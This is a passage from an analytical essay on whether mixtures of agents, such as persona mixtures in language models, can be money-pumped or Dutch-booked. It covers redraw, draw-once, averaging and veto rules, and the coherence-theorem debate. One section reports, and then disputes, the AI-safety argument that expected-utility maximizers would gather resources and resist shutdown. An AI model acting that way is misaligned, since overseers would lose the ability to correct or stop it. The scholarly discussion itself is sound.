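Uneven weights slow the money pump but don't stop it as long as both agents keep some weight. The loss is certain only if the trader can keep making offers for as long as it takes. At equal weights this condition hardly matters, since the chance of fewer than two swaps in 20 offers is about 1 in 50,000.

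If a trader can word each offer so that the agent that wants the swap gets a weight of 0.9, a round trip takes only about 2.2 offers. The same wording also makes a mixture that uses the top-choice or averaging rule pay at every offer, whereas with fixed, unequal weights it would settle on one item and keep it.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

Gustafsson doesn't find the simplest pumps very convincing. An agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational, so a fair pump has to let the agent know the whole set-up in advance. An agent with that knowledge can work backwards from the last offer and refuse the trades that would end in a loss.

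Foresight also helps the redraw mixture. Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly 20 offers and that only the final holding matters. The agent that acts at the twentieth offer will leave the system with its own favourite, whatever the system held before. So at equal weights neither agent has a reason to pay earlier, and the system loses at most $1.

Gustafsson replies to the foresight objection with a money pump in which the agent pays at the first step to avoid trades it expects to make later. We can adapt this to the redraw rule. Suppose the system will choose freely between A and B tomorrow, after a new draw, and a trader offers to fix the choice today for $40. Waiting is worth 0.5 to each agent, because the other agent is equally likely to be drawn tomorrow. Fixing the choice is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to whichever agent is acting today, after subtracting the fee. Either agent would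 therefore pay, so the system is certain to lose $40 and still has the same even chance of A or B that it would have had for free by waiting.

### Who bears the loss

Neither agent makes a mistake in these trades, because whichever one acts today gets 0.6 by accepting the trader's offer instead of 0.5 by waiting. The other agent gets −0.4. Before today's draw, each agent expects 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.1 if the system accepts and 0.5 if it waits. Both would therefore prefer to stop the system from accepting, but whichever one is drawn will accept.

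Gustafsson's arguments assume that an agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Under the redraw rule, the preferences in control change from one offer to the next, so the pump is no evidence against either agent's preferences. If two people with different preferences took turns spending from a joint account, a trader could drain it in the same way, and the sensible response would be to change the arrangement, not to call either person irrational. But the two people would still lose money, and so does the mixture. Any utility function over holdings and money that ranks more money above less ranks B above B with $2 missing, so the system as a whole isn't maximizing a function of that kind.

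When a language model trades on a user's behalf, the user pays the fees, whichever persona agreed to them. A user who is indifferent between A and B loses $2 on each round trip and gains nothing. The trades are easier to defend if the agents enjoy each item between trades. The swaps are then an expensive way of sharing, since agent 1 gets some time with A for its dollar and agent 2 gets some time with B.

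### Why drawing once stops the pump

Under the draw-once rule, the trader collects at most one fee. If the system pays to swap B for A, it must be acting as agent 1, and agent 1 will never pay to swap back.

The same holds for the memoryless mixture of Alexander and colleagues and for any series of trades, because a history's probability under the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the component agents. If every component has probability zero of completing the money pump, so does the mixture. No expected-utility maximizer that values money would complete it, because the agent would have to value A above B by more than the fee to pay for A, and B above A by more than the fee to pay to switch back.

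The argument depends on component agents that never complete the money pump's cycle of trades themselves. An agent that prefers A but chooses wrongly one time in ten needs 11.1 offers on average to complete the cycle, the same as a redraw mixture with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Somebody who saw only the trades couldn't tell the two apart. Drawing once still helps when the agents are noisy, because redrawing between two with opposite preferences at equal weights would cut the average to four.

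Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can escape money pumps by resolutely sticking to a plan. Gustafsson argues that they can't do so rationally. If someone plans to keep A but later prefers to trade it away, keeping it means choosing against their preference at that moment. He assumes that only the options still ahead should bear on a choice, a principle he calls decision-tree separability.

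From the outside, a draw-once mixture seems to break this principle. If it starts with A, it will pay to exchange A for B half the time, but if it has just paid to get A, it never will, although the options ahead are the same. Yet no component agent chooses against its preferences. The past matters only because it shows which agent is acting. The draw-once rule gets the benefit of resolute choice without the feature Gustafsson objects to. A resolute redraw mixture would be harder to defend, since agent 2 would have to carry out a plan that agent 1 had made for its own purposes.

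The draw can still be Pareto-dominated by a compromise, but no trader collects the difference.

### Wiping the memory

The draw-once rule requires a record of the past, either a stored draw or a list of earlier actions. A system might keep its holdings but lose this record, for example when a language model manages an account over many separate conversations. It may act as one agent within each conversation, but each new conversation starts from the original weights, so over the life of the account the system follows the redraw rule. With one offer per conversation and equal weights, a round trip takes four conversations on average.

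Losing money through forgetfulness may not be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses a woman who knows that she ate spaghetti last night and expects to have forgotten it in a year. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, so by then she will give a probability of 0.1 to having eaten it that night. A bookmaker who bets with her both now and a year from now can be sure of a profit. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock replied that the bookmaker has to remember the first bet after she has forgotten it, so the bookmaker is exploiting knowledge she lacks and her loss is not a sign of irrationality.

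Hitchcock's reply is less convincing for the swaps, because the trader needs to know only what the system currently holds, and the system has that information too. Two vending machines could run the pump, one exchanging B for A and the other A for B, each charging $1 per swap.

A designer could stop the pump by storing the draw with the account. Giving the system a list of its past trades would also work, provided the system treats the list as evidence about which agent it is. If the list shows that it paid for A yesterday, the mixture then gives agent 2 a weight of zero and declines to swap back.

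### A prize, a frog and a false belief

There is a good reason to ignore one's own actions, as the earlier umbrella example suggested. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. It correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. The model then has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is.

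The model imitates the expert by opening box 1 or box 2 with even odds. If it picks box 1 and treats this choice as it would treat one of the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1. It would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that instead. The true probability that the prize is in the chosen box is still 0.5, because the model chose at random. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

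Their cure is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, meaning something set from outside that carries no information about its usual causes. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

conditioning: new probability of θ ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: new probability of θ ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Intervening leaves out the middle factor, the probability that an expert who knew θ would take the action. Before it looks inside, the model then still gives the prize a probability of 0.5. It can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them.

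The difference matters more over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. Their expert played the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, but the expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best. If the model conditions on both the choice and the loss, the odds that machine 3 is the best double, and the probability rises from 20 percent to 33 percent. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to 8 percent.

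In two of three simulated runs of twenty rounds, the conditioning model settled mainly on a wrong machine. The intervening model was playing the best machine nearly all the time by the end of all three runs.

The same problem arises with language models, because their context contains their own earlier words as well as the user's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that goes back to offering cheeseburgers after the customer has twice explained that the menu is tacos. They recommend that a model treat its own words as interventions and the user's words as evidence.

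Training a model to do this is difficult because an expert who knows the hidden facts has to show what they would have done at every point the model reaches, including points the expert would never have reached. Recordings can't supply that, and Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone. They expect the error to be small when the observations make the hidden facts clear.

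### Learning which agent is acting

Applying this fix to goals makes the money pump possible again. Conditioning on a payment for A moves all the weight to agent 1, but treating the payment as an intervention leaves the weights equal, so the next offer to swap back has a 50% chance of being accepted.

Ortega and colleagues point out that their rule amounts to Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis afresh at each step. This works well for slot machines because the payouts soon show which hypothesis is right, and the draws stop varying. But no observation shows whether the system should prefer A or B, so if the weights cover what to want as well as what is true, the system may keep redrawing its goal forever.

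One way to avoid a certain loss is to let the system learn from its actions which agent it is, but nothing about the world. After each action, we multiply each agent's weight by the probability that this agent would have taken the action if it knew only what the system knows. The system's beliefs about the world change only when it observes something. We infer from the work of Ortega and colleagues and of Alexander and colleagues that this method avoids the loss, but neither paper proves it.

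In the box example, an agent that wants the prize but doesn't know where it is is equally likely to open either box, so opening box 1 gives no information about the prize. Agent 1 would pay for A and agent 2 would not, so paying for A still identifies agent 1.

| What the system learns from its own actions | Probability of a prize in the box it picks | Response to repeated swap offers |
|---|---|---|
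| Everything an expert's action would show | 1 | Settles on one agent |
| Nothing | 0.5 | Keeps redrawing, so a trader can pump it |
| Only which agent is acting | 0.5 | Settles on one agent |

The question must be what each agent would do with the system's knowledge instead of its own. Suppose half of the recorded experts wanted the prize, the other half wanted the frog, and all of them knew which box to open. A system that imitates them opens box 1 and finds the frog. If it treats its choice as an expert's, it has to conclude that it wanted whatever it found, so it will pursue frogs from then on.

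The reasoning of Ortega and colleagues gives the proposal some support. They note that the right update depends on what causes what. If the choice of box came first and determined where the prize went, then opening box 1 would settle that the prize was there. In a mixture with no stored draw, nothing determines which agent is acting until the system acts, so letting the action settle that question is not a delusion.

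The proposal applies only to weights that represent which agent is acting. In the earlier restaurant example, the weights were probabilities that a person eats meat. An assistant learns nothing about the person's diet by booking a steakhouse, so it should not change those weights afterward. It can keep them fixed without being vulnerable to a money pump if it averages the utilities, because it then never draws a utility function at random.

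Component agents may also differ in beliefs as well as goals. The fact that the system has acted as agent 1 is not evidence that agent 1's forecasts are accurate. The system would therefore need one set of weights for which agent's goals it is pursuing and another for which agent's beliefs it trusts. If it handles the second set badly, it can lose for certain on bets even when its goals never change.

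### Bets at a single time

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however events turn out, although the bettor accepts each one as fair. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens, and an agent will buy or sell it at a price equal to the probability the agent gives the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia states that if the agent's prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. It also states that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set does, as Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955.

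Linear pooling, or averaging probabilities, is safe in this sense. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20, 60 and 70 percent, which average 50 percent. Their probabilities that polio will survive are 80, 40 and 30 percent, which also average 50 percent, so the two averages add up to 1, as the probability axioms require. Averaging also preserves the other axioms.

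A system that redraws an agent for each quote can be made to lose for certain. Suppose agent 1 gives event E a probability of 0.9 and agent 2 gives it 0.1. If the system draws agent 1, it will buy a ticket on E for $0.90, and if it then draws agent 2, it will sell one for $0.10. The two tickets cancel out, so it has lost $0.80 whether or not E happens. At equal weights, half of all pairs of quotes will differ like this. The loss is possible because the quotes come from different sets of beliefs, even though each set is coherent.

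A draw-once system can't be made to lose for certain this way, because no coherent component agent would accept both bets, and the mixture can't produce a history that none of its components would produce. An averaging system quotes $0.50 each time, so a bookmaker gains nothing by asking twice.

### Bets before and after the evidence

Even an averaging system can lose for certain if it doesn't update its weights when evidence arrives. For example, suppose two equally weighted agents disagree about E and about a second event, H.

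| | Probability of E | Probability of H if E happens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bookmaker first sells the system a ticket that pays $1 if H happens, with a full refund if E doesn't happen. The averaged probability of E is 0.5. The averaged probability that both E and H happen is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, so the fair price of the ticket is 0.4/0.5 = $0.80.

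If E happens, agent 1 is certain that H is true and agent 2 is certain that it is false. Because the weights are fixed, the system now values the ticket at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = $0.50, and the bookmaker buys it back at that price. The bookmaker has made $0.30 if E happens and nothing otherwise.

To profit in both cases, the bookmaker adds a side bet at the start. The system pays $0.15 for a ticket that pays $0.30 if E happens, which is a fair price at a probability of 0.5.

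| | E happens | E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the ticket on H | −$0.80 | −$0.80 |
| Price of the side bet | −$0.15 | −$0.15 |
| Refund | none | +$0.80 |
| Payout from the side bet | +$0.30 | none |
| Sale of the ticket on H | +$0.50 | none |
| Total | −$0.15 | −$0.15 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this strategy to the philosopher David Lewis. The loss always equals the gap between the conditional price and the later price times the probability of E, so here it is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15.

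Posterior weights close the gap. Agent 1 gave E a probability of 0.8 and agent 2 gave it 0.2, so after E their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The system then values the ticket at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = $0.80, the price it paid. This is no accident of the numbers. After E, agent i's posterior weight is proportional to wᵢ·Pᵢ(E), and

wᵢ·Pᵢ(E) · Pᵢ(H if E) = wᵢ·Pᵢ(E and H)

Summing this over the agents and dividing by the averaged probability of E gives the conditional price the system quoted at the start. Updating the agents and their weights is therefore the same as updating the averaged belief by Bayes' rule.

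A system that updates too little, as language models seem to do with repeated examples, loses less. If the odds here moved to 2:1 instead of 4:1, the later price would be about $0.67, and the same strategy would take about $0.07 from it.

The bookmaker needs to know in advance what the later price will be. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the strategy can't guarantee a profit from somebody who hasn't settled beforehand how they will depart from Bayes' rule. This gives a system with fixed weights little protection, because anybody who knows the agents' beliefs can work out the later price. The system could also refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who reversed every bet would hand it a certain gain. For these reasons the Stanford Encyclopedia treats a Dutch book mainly as a sign that an agent's valuations conflict, and less as a forecast of bankruptcy. In the example, the system sets two prices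 for the same ticket in the same circumstances, one beforehand and one afterwards.

### A board that loses $1,000

The agents need not disagree as sharply as they do in that example. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) imagine a company board that averages its members' probabilities with fixed weights. Half of the members give an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half swap these probabilities. All the members consider the two outcomes independent.

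A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one of the two factories succeeds. Every board member gives this a probability of 5/9, so the bet is worth about $20,560 and the board takes it. A year later the anvil factory fails. The broker then offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average probability for that is 1/2, so the bet is worth $18,500 and the board takes it. The board has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds.

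If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a matching bet on the balloon factory's success. The board would lose $1,000 either way, even if the broker explained the scheme beforehand. The scheme would not guarantee a loss for any member betting alone, because each would accept the second bet in only one of the two cases.

The board would have avoided the certain loss if it had used posterior weights. The members who doubted the anvils gave their failure a probability of 2/3, and the others gave it 1/3, so those are the two groups' weights after the failure. The probability that the balloons fail too is then 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The second bet would be worth about $16,440, and the board would turn it down.

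Another way to avoid the loss is to keep the weights fixed and take the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each combination of outcomes. In this example, all four combinations then get a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds becomes 1/2, so the board values the first bet at $18,500 and refuses it. The broker makes nothing, but the board has refused a bet that every member wanted, even though they all agreed on the chance that exactly one factory would succeed.

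Russell and colleagues prove that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable if the group's probabilities depend only on its members' current probabilities. No such rule can simultaneously be consistent with Bayesian updating, treat all members alike, treat all possibilities alike, and adopt every probability on which the members agree. They also show that a fixed weighted average is consistent with Bayesian updating only if one member has all the weight.

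These results don't apply to posterior weights, because posterior weights depend on the past. Two boards whose members now hold the same opinions can have different weights if their members made different predictions earlier. A mixture therefore has to keep the evidence, or at least the resulting weights, along with its agents' current beliefs. If a language model's conversation contains the evidence, the model can recompute the weights each time it reads the conversation. But if a system starts a new session with each agent's updated beliefs and resets the weights to 50/50, it will sell the ticket on H for $0.50 after buying it for $0.80, even though it updated correctly before the reset.

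## What coherence theorems say about a mixture

A mixture that follows the redraw rule or the top-choice rule can lose money for certain, and neither rule makes it an expected-utility maximizer. Many writers on AI safety generalize from cases like these. They claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. These writers call the mathematical results behind their claim coherence theorems. If the claim is true, every mixture that isn't an expected-utility maximizer will follow a dominated strategy in some situation.

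The claim is the first step in an argument about future AI. According to the argument, capable systems will avoid dominated strategies and so come to maximize expected utility, and expected-utility maximizers will probably gather resources and resist being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports the first step.

### What the theorems prove

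Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem involves no trades or losses, so it gives an agent that violates one of the four axioms no reason to start satisfying it. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem does involve a guaranteed loss, but it concerns only beliefs. An agent with coherent probabilities can still prefer contracts in a cycle, like Gustafsson's professor. The theorem also assumes that the agent has one price for each ticket, at which it will both buy and sell. It doesn't cover an agent that would buy at 40 cents, sell at 60 and do nothing in between.

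Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to the claim. The walker from the first section gets utility 5 from carrying an umbrella in any weather, and 0 in rain or 10 in dry weather from leaving it behind. Suppose the walker could also take a small, leaky umbrella, worth 2 in rain and 6 in dry weather. Tossing a coin between the good umbrella and none gives an expected utility of 2.5 in rain and 7.5 in dry weather, so the leaky one is dominated. It is also never the best choice at any probability of rain, because the good umbrella beats it above 1/4 and no umbrella beats it below 2/3. In general, by Wald's theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a positive chance.

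So a walker who avoids dominated policies acts as if they assigned probabilities. But we could compare the policies only because the walker already had a utility for each result. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

That leaves money-pump arguments, which Gustafsson has constructed for each of the four axioms. Thornley points out that these aren't theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how an agent chooses. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they depend heavily on whether an agent can safely leave some options unranked.

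### Unranked options

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. We can tell the difference by improving one option slightly. Somebody indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills each will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Somebody who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

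The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against them. Suppose the owner of the egg swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the same egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but together they cost a dollar. Thornley responds with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An owner who follows this policy keeps the album after giving up the egg. This is no sacrifice, because the owner doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

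This policy never forces an agent to choose against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it looks ahead, and it knows what offers are coming. To force such a choice, the policy would have to exclude everything the agent most wanted at some later step. By transitivity, every option at that step would then be worse than something the agent had turned down earlier, and an agent that looked ahead would never have gone there. The policy also requires memory, and one commenter asked whether that is the best use of the agent's resources. After another commenter's counterexample, Thornley limited the policy to cases where the agent has resolved no uncertainty between turning down the earlier option and making the later choice. Someone who turns down a sure prize for a better gamble, and loses, should be free to accept a slightly smaller sure prize afterwards.

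### The replies to Thornley

In one of the comments about the title, habryka said that these are plainly theorems about coherence, and that one might as well say there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions can fail. The complaint about the wording is fair, but it doesn't supply a theorem that links failing to maximize expected utility to pursuing a dominated strategy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main proponents of coherence arguments, tried to show that preferences must be transitive and complete, and then used Wald's theorem to conclude that the agent maximizes expected utility. For transitivity, he argued that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for each step around the cycle. For completeness, he argued that an agent with no preference between two options won't object to swapping them, so a trader can use those swaps to complete other cycles. Thornley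 replied that the first argument rules out only cycles, which is weaker than establishing transitivity, and that an agent following the policy would object to some of the swaps in the second. Yudkowsky compared this reply to pointing at a rock, which escapes domination by having no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences can be arbitrarily capable.

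Charlie Steiner raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that an agent that always acts consistently with its past choices will look more and more like an agent with complete preferences from the outside. Thornley accepted that this happens after a wide enough variety of choices, but said that it might take a very long time or never happen.

Another commenter considered an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Given a free choice between A and C, it sometimes takes C. If C comes with a chance to buy upgrades to B and then A for a penny each, the agent foresees that it will end up with A and two pennies fewer, so it pays a penny to take A at once and avoid the extra options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though not dominated. The commenter preferred to keep transitivity and conjectured that an agent with gaps but no such failures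 behaves as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function and then followed that function throughout, which is the draw-once rule.

### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) shows how a committee of maximizers can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable. The committee always holds some option, and it accepts a trade only if no member loses. We also require that at least one member gains, and neither condition depends on the members' weights.

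Suppose agents 1 and 2 have the same utilities as in the first money pump, where a dollar was worth 0.01 to each.

| The committee holds | Offer | Change for agent 1 | Change for agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | −1 | +1 | Agent 1 vetoes |
| B | A | +1 | −1 | Agent 2 vetoes |
| B | A and $5 | +1.05 | −0.95 | Agent 2 vetoes |
| A, with $1 missing | A, with the dollar restored | +0.01 | +0.01 | Both accept |

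The trader who took money from the redraw mixture can't take any from the committee, because a member vetoes the first swap. A longer series of trades would fail too. No trade the committee accepts leaves either member worse off, but returning the committee to where it started with less money would leave both worse off.

Yet no utility function describes these choices. The committee won't trade A for B or B for A, so a utility function would have to assign them equal utility. The committee also won't trade in either direction between B and A minus a dollar, so those would have to be equal too. Then A and A minus a dollar would have equal utility, but both members prefer A. The committee's preferences violate only the completeness axiom. They are transitive because if both members prefer A to B and B to C, both prefer A to C, and they satisfy independence for a similar reason.

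Wentworth shows that committees of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. His main real-world example is a financial market, where traders make only the exchanges that suit them. Traders can't easily exploit an efficient market, but it generally has no utility function, because its behavior depends on how past trades have divided the wealth.

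The veto rule requires a status quo, so it gives no answer if somebody offers A or B when the committee has neither. A language model answering a fresh question is often in that position. Under the rule, each member compares a trade with what the committee already holds, whereas Lee and colleagues test pooled agents by comparing belonging to the pool with acting alone.

### Filling the gaps by contract

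As Thornley noted, the veto can also make the committee miss out on money. Suppose the committee holds A, and a trader offers to swap it for B and then to swap B for A plus a dollar. Agent 1 vetoes the first swap, so the committee ends up with A instead of A plus a dollar.

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine two friends, David and John, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. We can calculate how much worse off the vetoes make them if they start with plain cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

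| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Final chance with vetoes | Final chance with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with each. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9. This probability keeps anchovy exactly as likely as before, so the contract only moves 4.8 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni. That raises each friend's expected utility from 3.02 to 3.07, and both would gain however strongly they felt about anchovy.

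If David gives up his veto, the pair have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, only anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked, and a utility function that gives them equal value fits the remaining choices. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any committee whose unranked pairs rule out a utility function can always gain by ranking some of them, so it will keep making contracts until it is a utility maximizer. Like the draw-once rule, the contract picks a ranking at random at the start and keeps to it, but the contract's ranking can be a compromise that matches neither friend's own.

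Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps in their argument. David and John ignore future offers when they trade, but consider them when they sign the contract. That makes more sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences of an agent that will later act without foresight. David and John must also agree on how likely each offer is, since otherwise there may be no probability they would both accept in the contract.

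### Planning ahead without a contract

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies that an agent with foresight doesn't need to complete its preferences. Under his proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans, rules out any that is worse than another plan available now or earlier, and picks freely from the rest. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. For an agent that replans at every step, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption for an agent that reasons backwards from the end.

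For David and John, a plan would cover every possible sequence of offers. A plan that uses their two vetoes gives each of them 3.02. If they gave up both vetoes, David would expect 3.06 and John 3.10. Petersen's rule therefore excludes the plan with the vetoes, so they get the benefit of a contract without signing one.

The first commenter on Petersen's post thought that this undermined his argument, because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen had anticipated the worry with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water. He also considers agents that meet choices they had never thought of. Their past choices can settle some later ones, but some always stay open.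 If the options fall into several classes, with every pair comparable inside a class and none across classes, at least one option from each class remains open to a free choice.

Critch and Russell's lemma about Alice and Bob's robot helps settle this dispute for a committee of maximizers that can randomize between plans. In any one decision problem, a committee that avoids dominated plans acts exactly like the averaging rule with some set of weights, as the commenter suspected. But those weights aren't fixed in advance, so with A, B and C on offer, the committee may take A in one conversation, B in the next and C in a third. No utility function makes each of these the only best choice. The more of its future an agent plans at once, the less freedom it has to change its weights, since an agent that planned its whole life at the start would choose them only once.

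### Coalitions of utilities

Incomplete preferences are only one way to violate the four axioms. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) work out what happens if we keep independence and drop any combination of the other three. They note that their results especially suit a decision-maker made up of distinct individuals, and that such a decision-maker will routinely violate transitivity.

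Their basic theorem uses coalitions, which are sets of utility functions. Preferences satisfy independence if and only if there is some collection of coalitions such that lottery L is at least as good as lottery M exactly when every coalition has a member that ranks L at least as high as M. So L is not at least as good as M exactly when all members of some coalition strictly prefer M. Each further axiom restricts the coalitions.

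| Structure of the coalitions | When L is at least as good as M | What holds besides independence and continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Each has one member | Every agent agrees | Transitivity |
| There is only one coalition | At least one agent agrees | Completeness, and transitivity for strict preferences |
| Any two share a member | No coalition unanimously prefers M | Completeness, but cycles are possible |
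| All share a member | No coalition unanimously prefers M | Completeness, and no cycles of strict preference |

The first row describes the committee with vetoes. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that all preferences satisfying every axiom except completeness have this form, though the set of agents may be infinite.

The top-choice rule, applied to pairs, belongs further down the table. Its coalitions are the groups of agents with more than half the weight. Any two of these groups share a member, since their weights total more than 1, so the rule can rank every pair except exact ties. In the three-agent cycle, the coalitions are agents 1 and 2, agents 2 and 3, and agents 1 and 3. No agent is in all of them, so a cycle is possible. An agent with more than half the weight would belong to every coalition.

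The second row helps explain the redraw rule. That rule produces choice probabilities, not preferences, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But a trader who keeps making offers can eventually complete any swap that at least one agent approves. Hara and colleagues give an example of the problem with preferences that need only one agent's approval, restated here in dollars. One agent values x dollars at x and another at x². The first finds a sure $0.50 as good as a 50% chance of $1, and the second prefers that gamble to a sure $0.60. Only the second approves trading $0.60 for the gamble, and only the first approves trading the gamble for $0.50, although both prefer $0.60 to $0.50. This loss is possible even though the strict preferences contain no cycle.

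### Which premise each rule breaks

We can now ask which premise each rule violates and what the mixture loses as a result. The fairest way to measure that loss is by the component agents' own utilities, because an outcome then counts as a loss for the mixture only if no agent gains and at least one loses.

| Rule | Premise that fails | Cost by the agents' own standards |
|---|---|---|
| Draw-once | Completeness, before the draw | No pump, but a compromise may give every agent a higher expected utility |
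| Redraw | Completeness, and stable preferences from one choice to the next | A certain loss to a patient trader |
| Top-choice | Transitivity, if no agent has more than half the weight | A certain loss whenever the votes form a cycle |
| Averaging, with fixed weights and shared beliefs | None | None |
| Averaging, with weights that follow Bayes' rule | None, once outcomes include which agent is the right one | None |
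| Averaging, with weights that follow the wording | Independence, or stable preferences | A certain loss to a trader who controls the wording |
| Veto | Completeness | None with foresight, but possibly a lower expected utility without it |

By Thornley's test, the draw-once rule produces a preferential gap before the draw. The system is equally likely to take A or B, and adding a dollar to A doesn't change those odds, whereas an agent indifferent between A and B would then always choose A. After the draw, the gap is gone and every premise holds.

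The fourth row assumes shared beliefs because of the impossibility theorems for groups whose members' beliefs differ. The fifth row avoids that problem by letting each agent's influence depend on its predictions.

The committee with vetoes and foresight in the table is a counterexample to the general claim, because it isn't a maximizer but never follows a dominated plan. The table also shows that you can't reliably tell how much a system loses from the fact that it breaks a premise. The draw-once rule and the redraw rule both leave A and B unranked, but only the redraw rule can be pumped. The two rules differ in whether the system's later choices depend on its earlier ones, which none of the four axioms covers.

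### Whether a mixture can be exploited

A mixture that redraws its agents has no stable preferences of its own, so a trader who takes its money hasn't obviously exploited it. Thornley makes a similar point about an agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has wasted its money if it cares about flavours, but it may have got what it paid for if it cares about the sequence of trades. Another commenter asked why an agent whose cyclic preferences conflict with its preference for keeping its money should give up the cyclic ones. It could equally well decide that it doesn't mind paying.

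In the money pumps, the loss is real even if the mixture as a whole has no preference about it. Neither agent has a preference for cycling through trades, and both prefer B to B with two dollars less, because the preference for money is the one thing they agree on.

But this standard leaves many cases undecided. When a drift in the weights made an averaging mixture take A instead of C, agent 1 gained 0.2 and agent 2 lost 0.8. That is a transfer between agents, and without a common utility scale we can't even say whether total utility fell.

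The standard also weakens as the mixture grows. If even one agent enjoys giving money away, the agents no longer all object to losing two dollars, and a language model that has learned thousands of personas has probably learned one like that. If such a model is trading with somebody else's money, the owner's preferences are a better test of whether it has been exploited.

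## Tests of the mixture account on language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues treated a language model as a single agent with noisy choices. They asked models to choose between pairs of options and fitted a Thurstone model to the answers, which gives each option a fixed utility and adds an independent random error to each choice. This approach treats cycles in the choices as noise. If that is right, one utility function describes a language model well enough and a mixture of agents is unnecessary. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that this approach is wrong, but they differ on what should replace it.

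### Testing for a single noisy ranking

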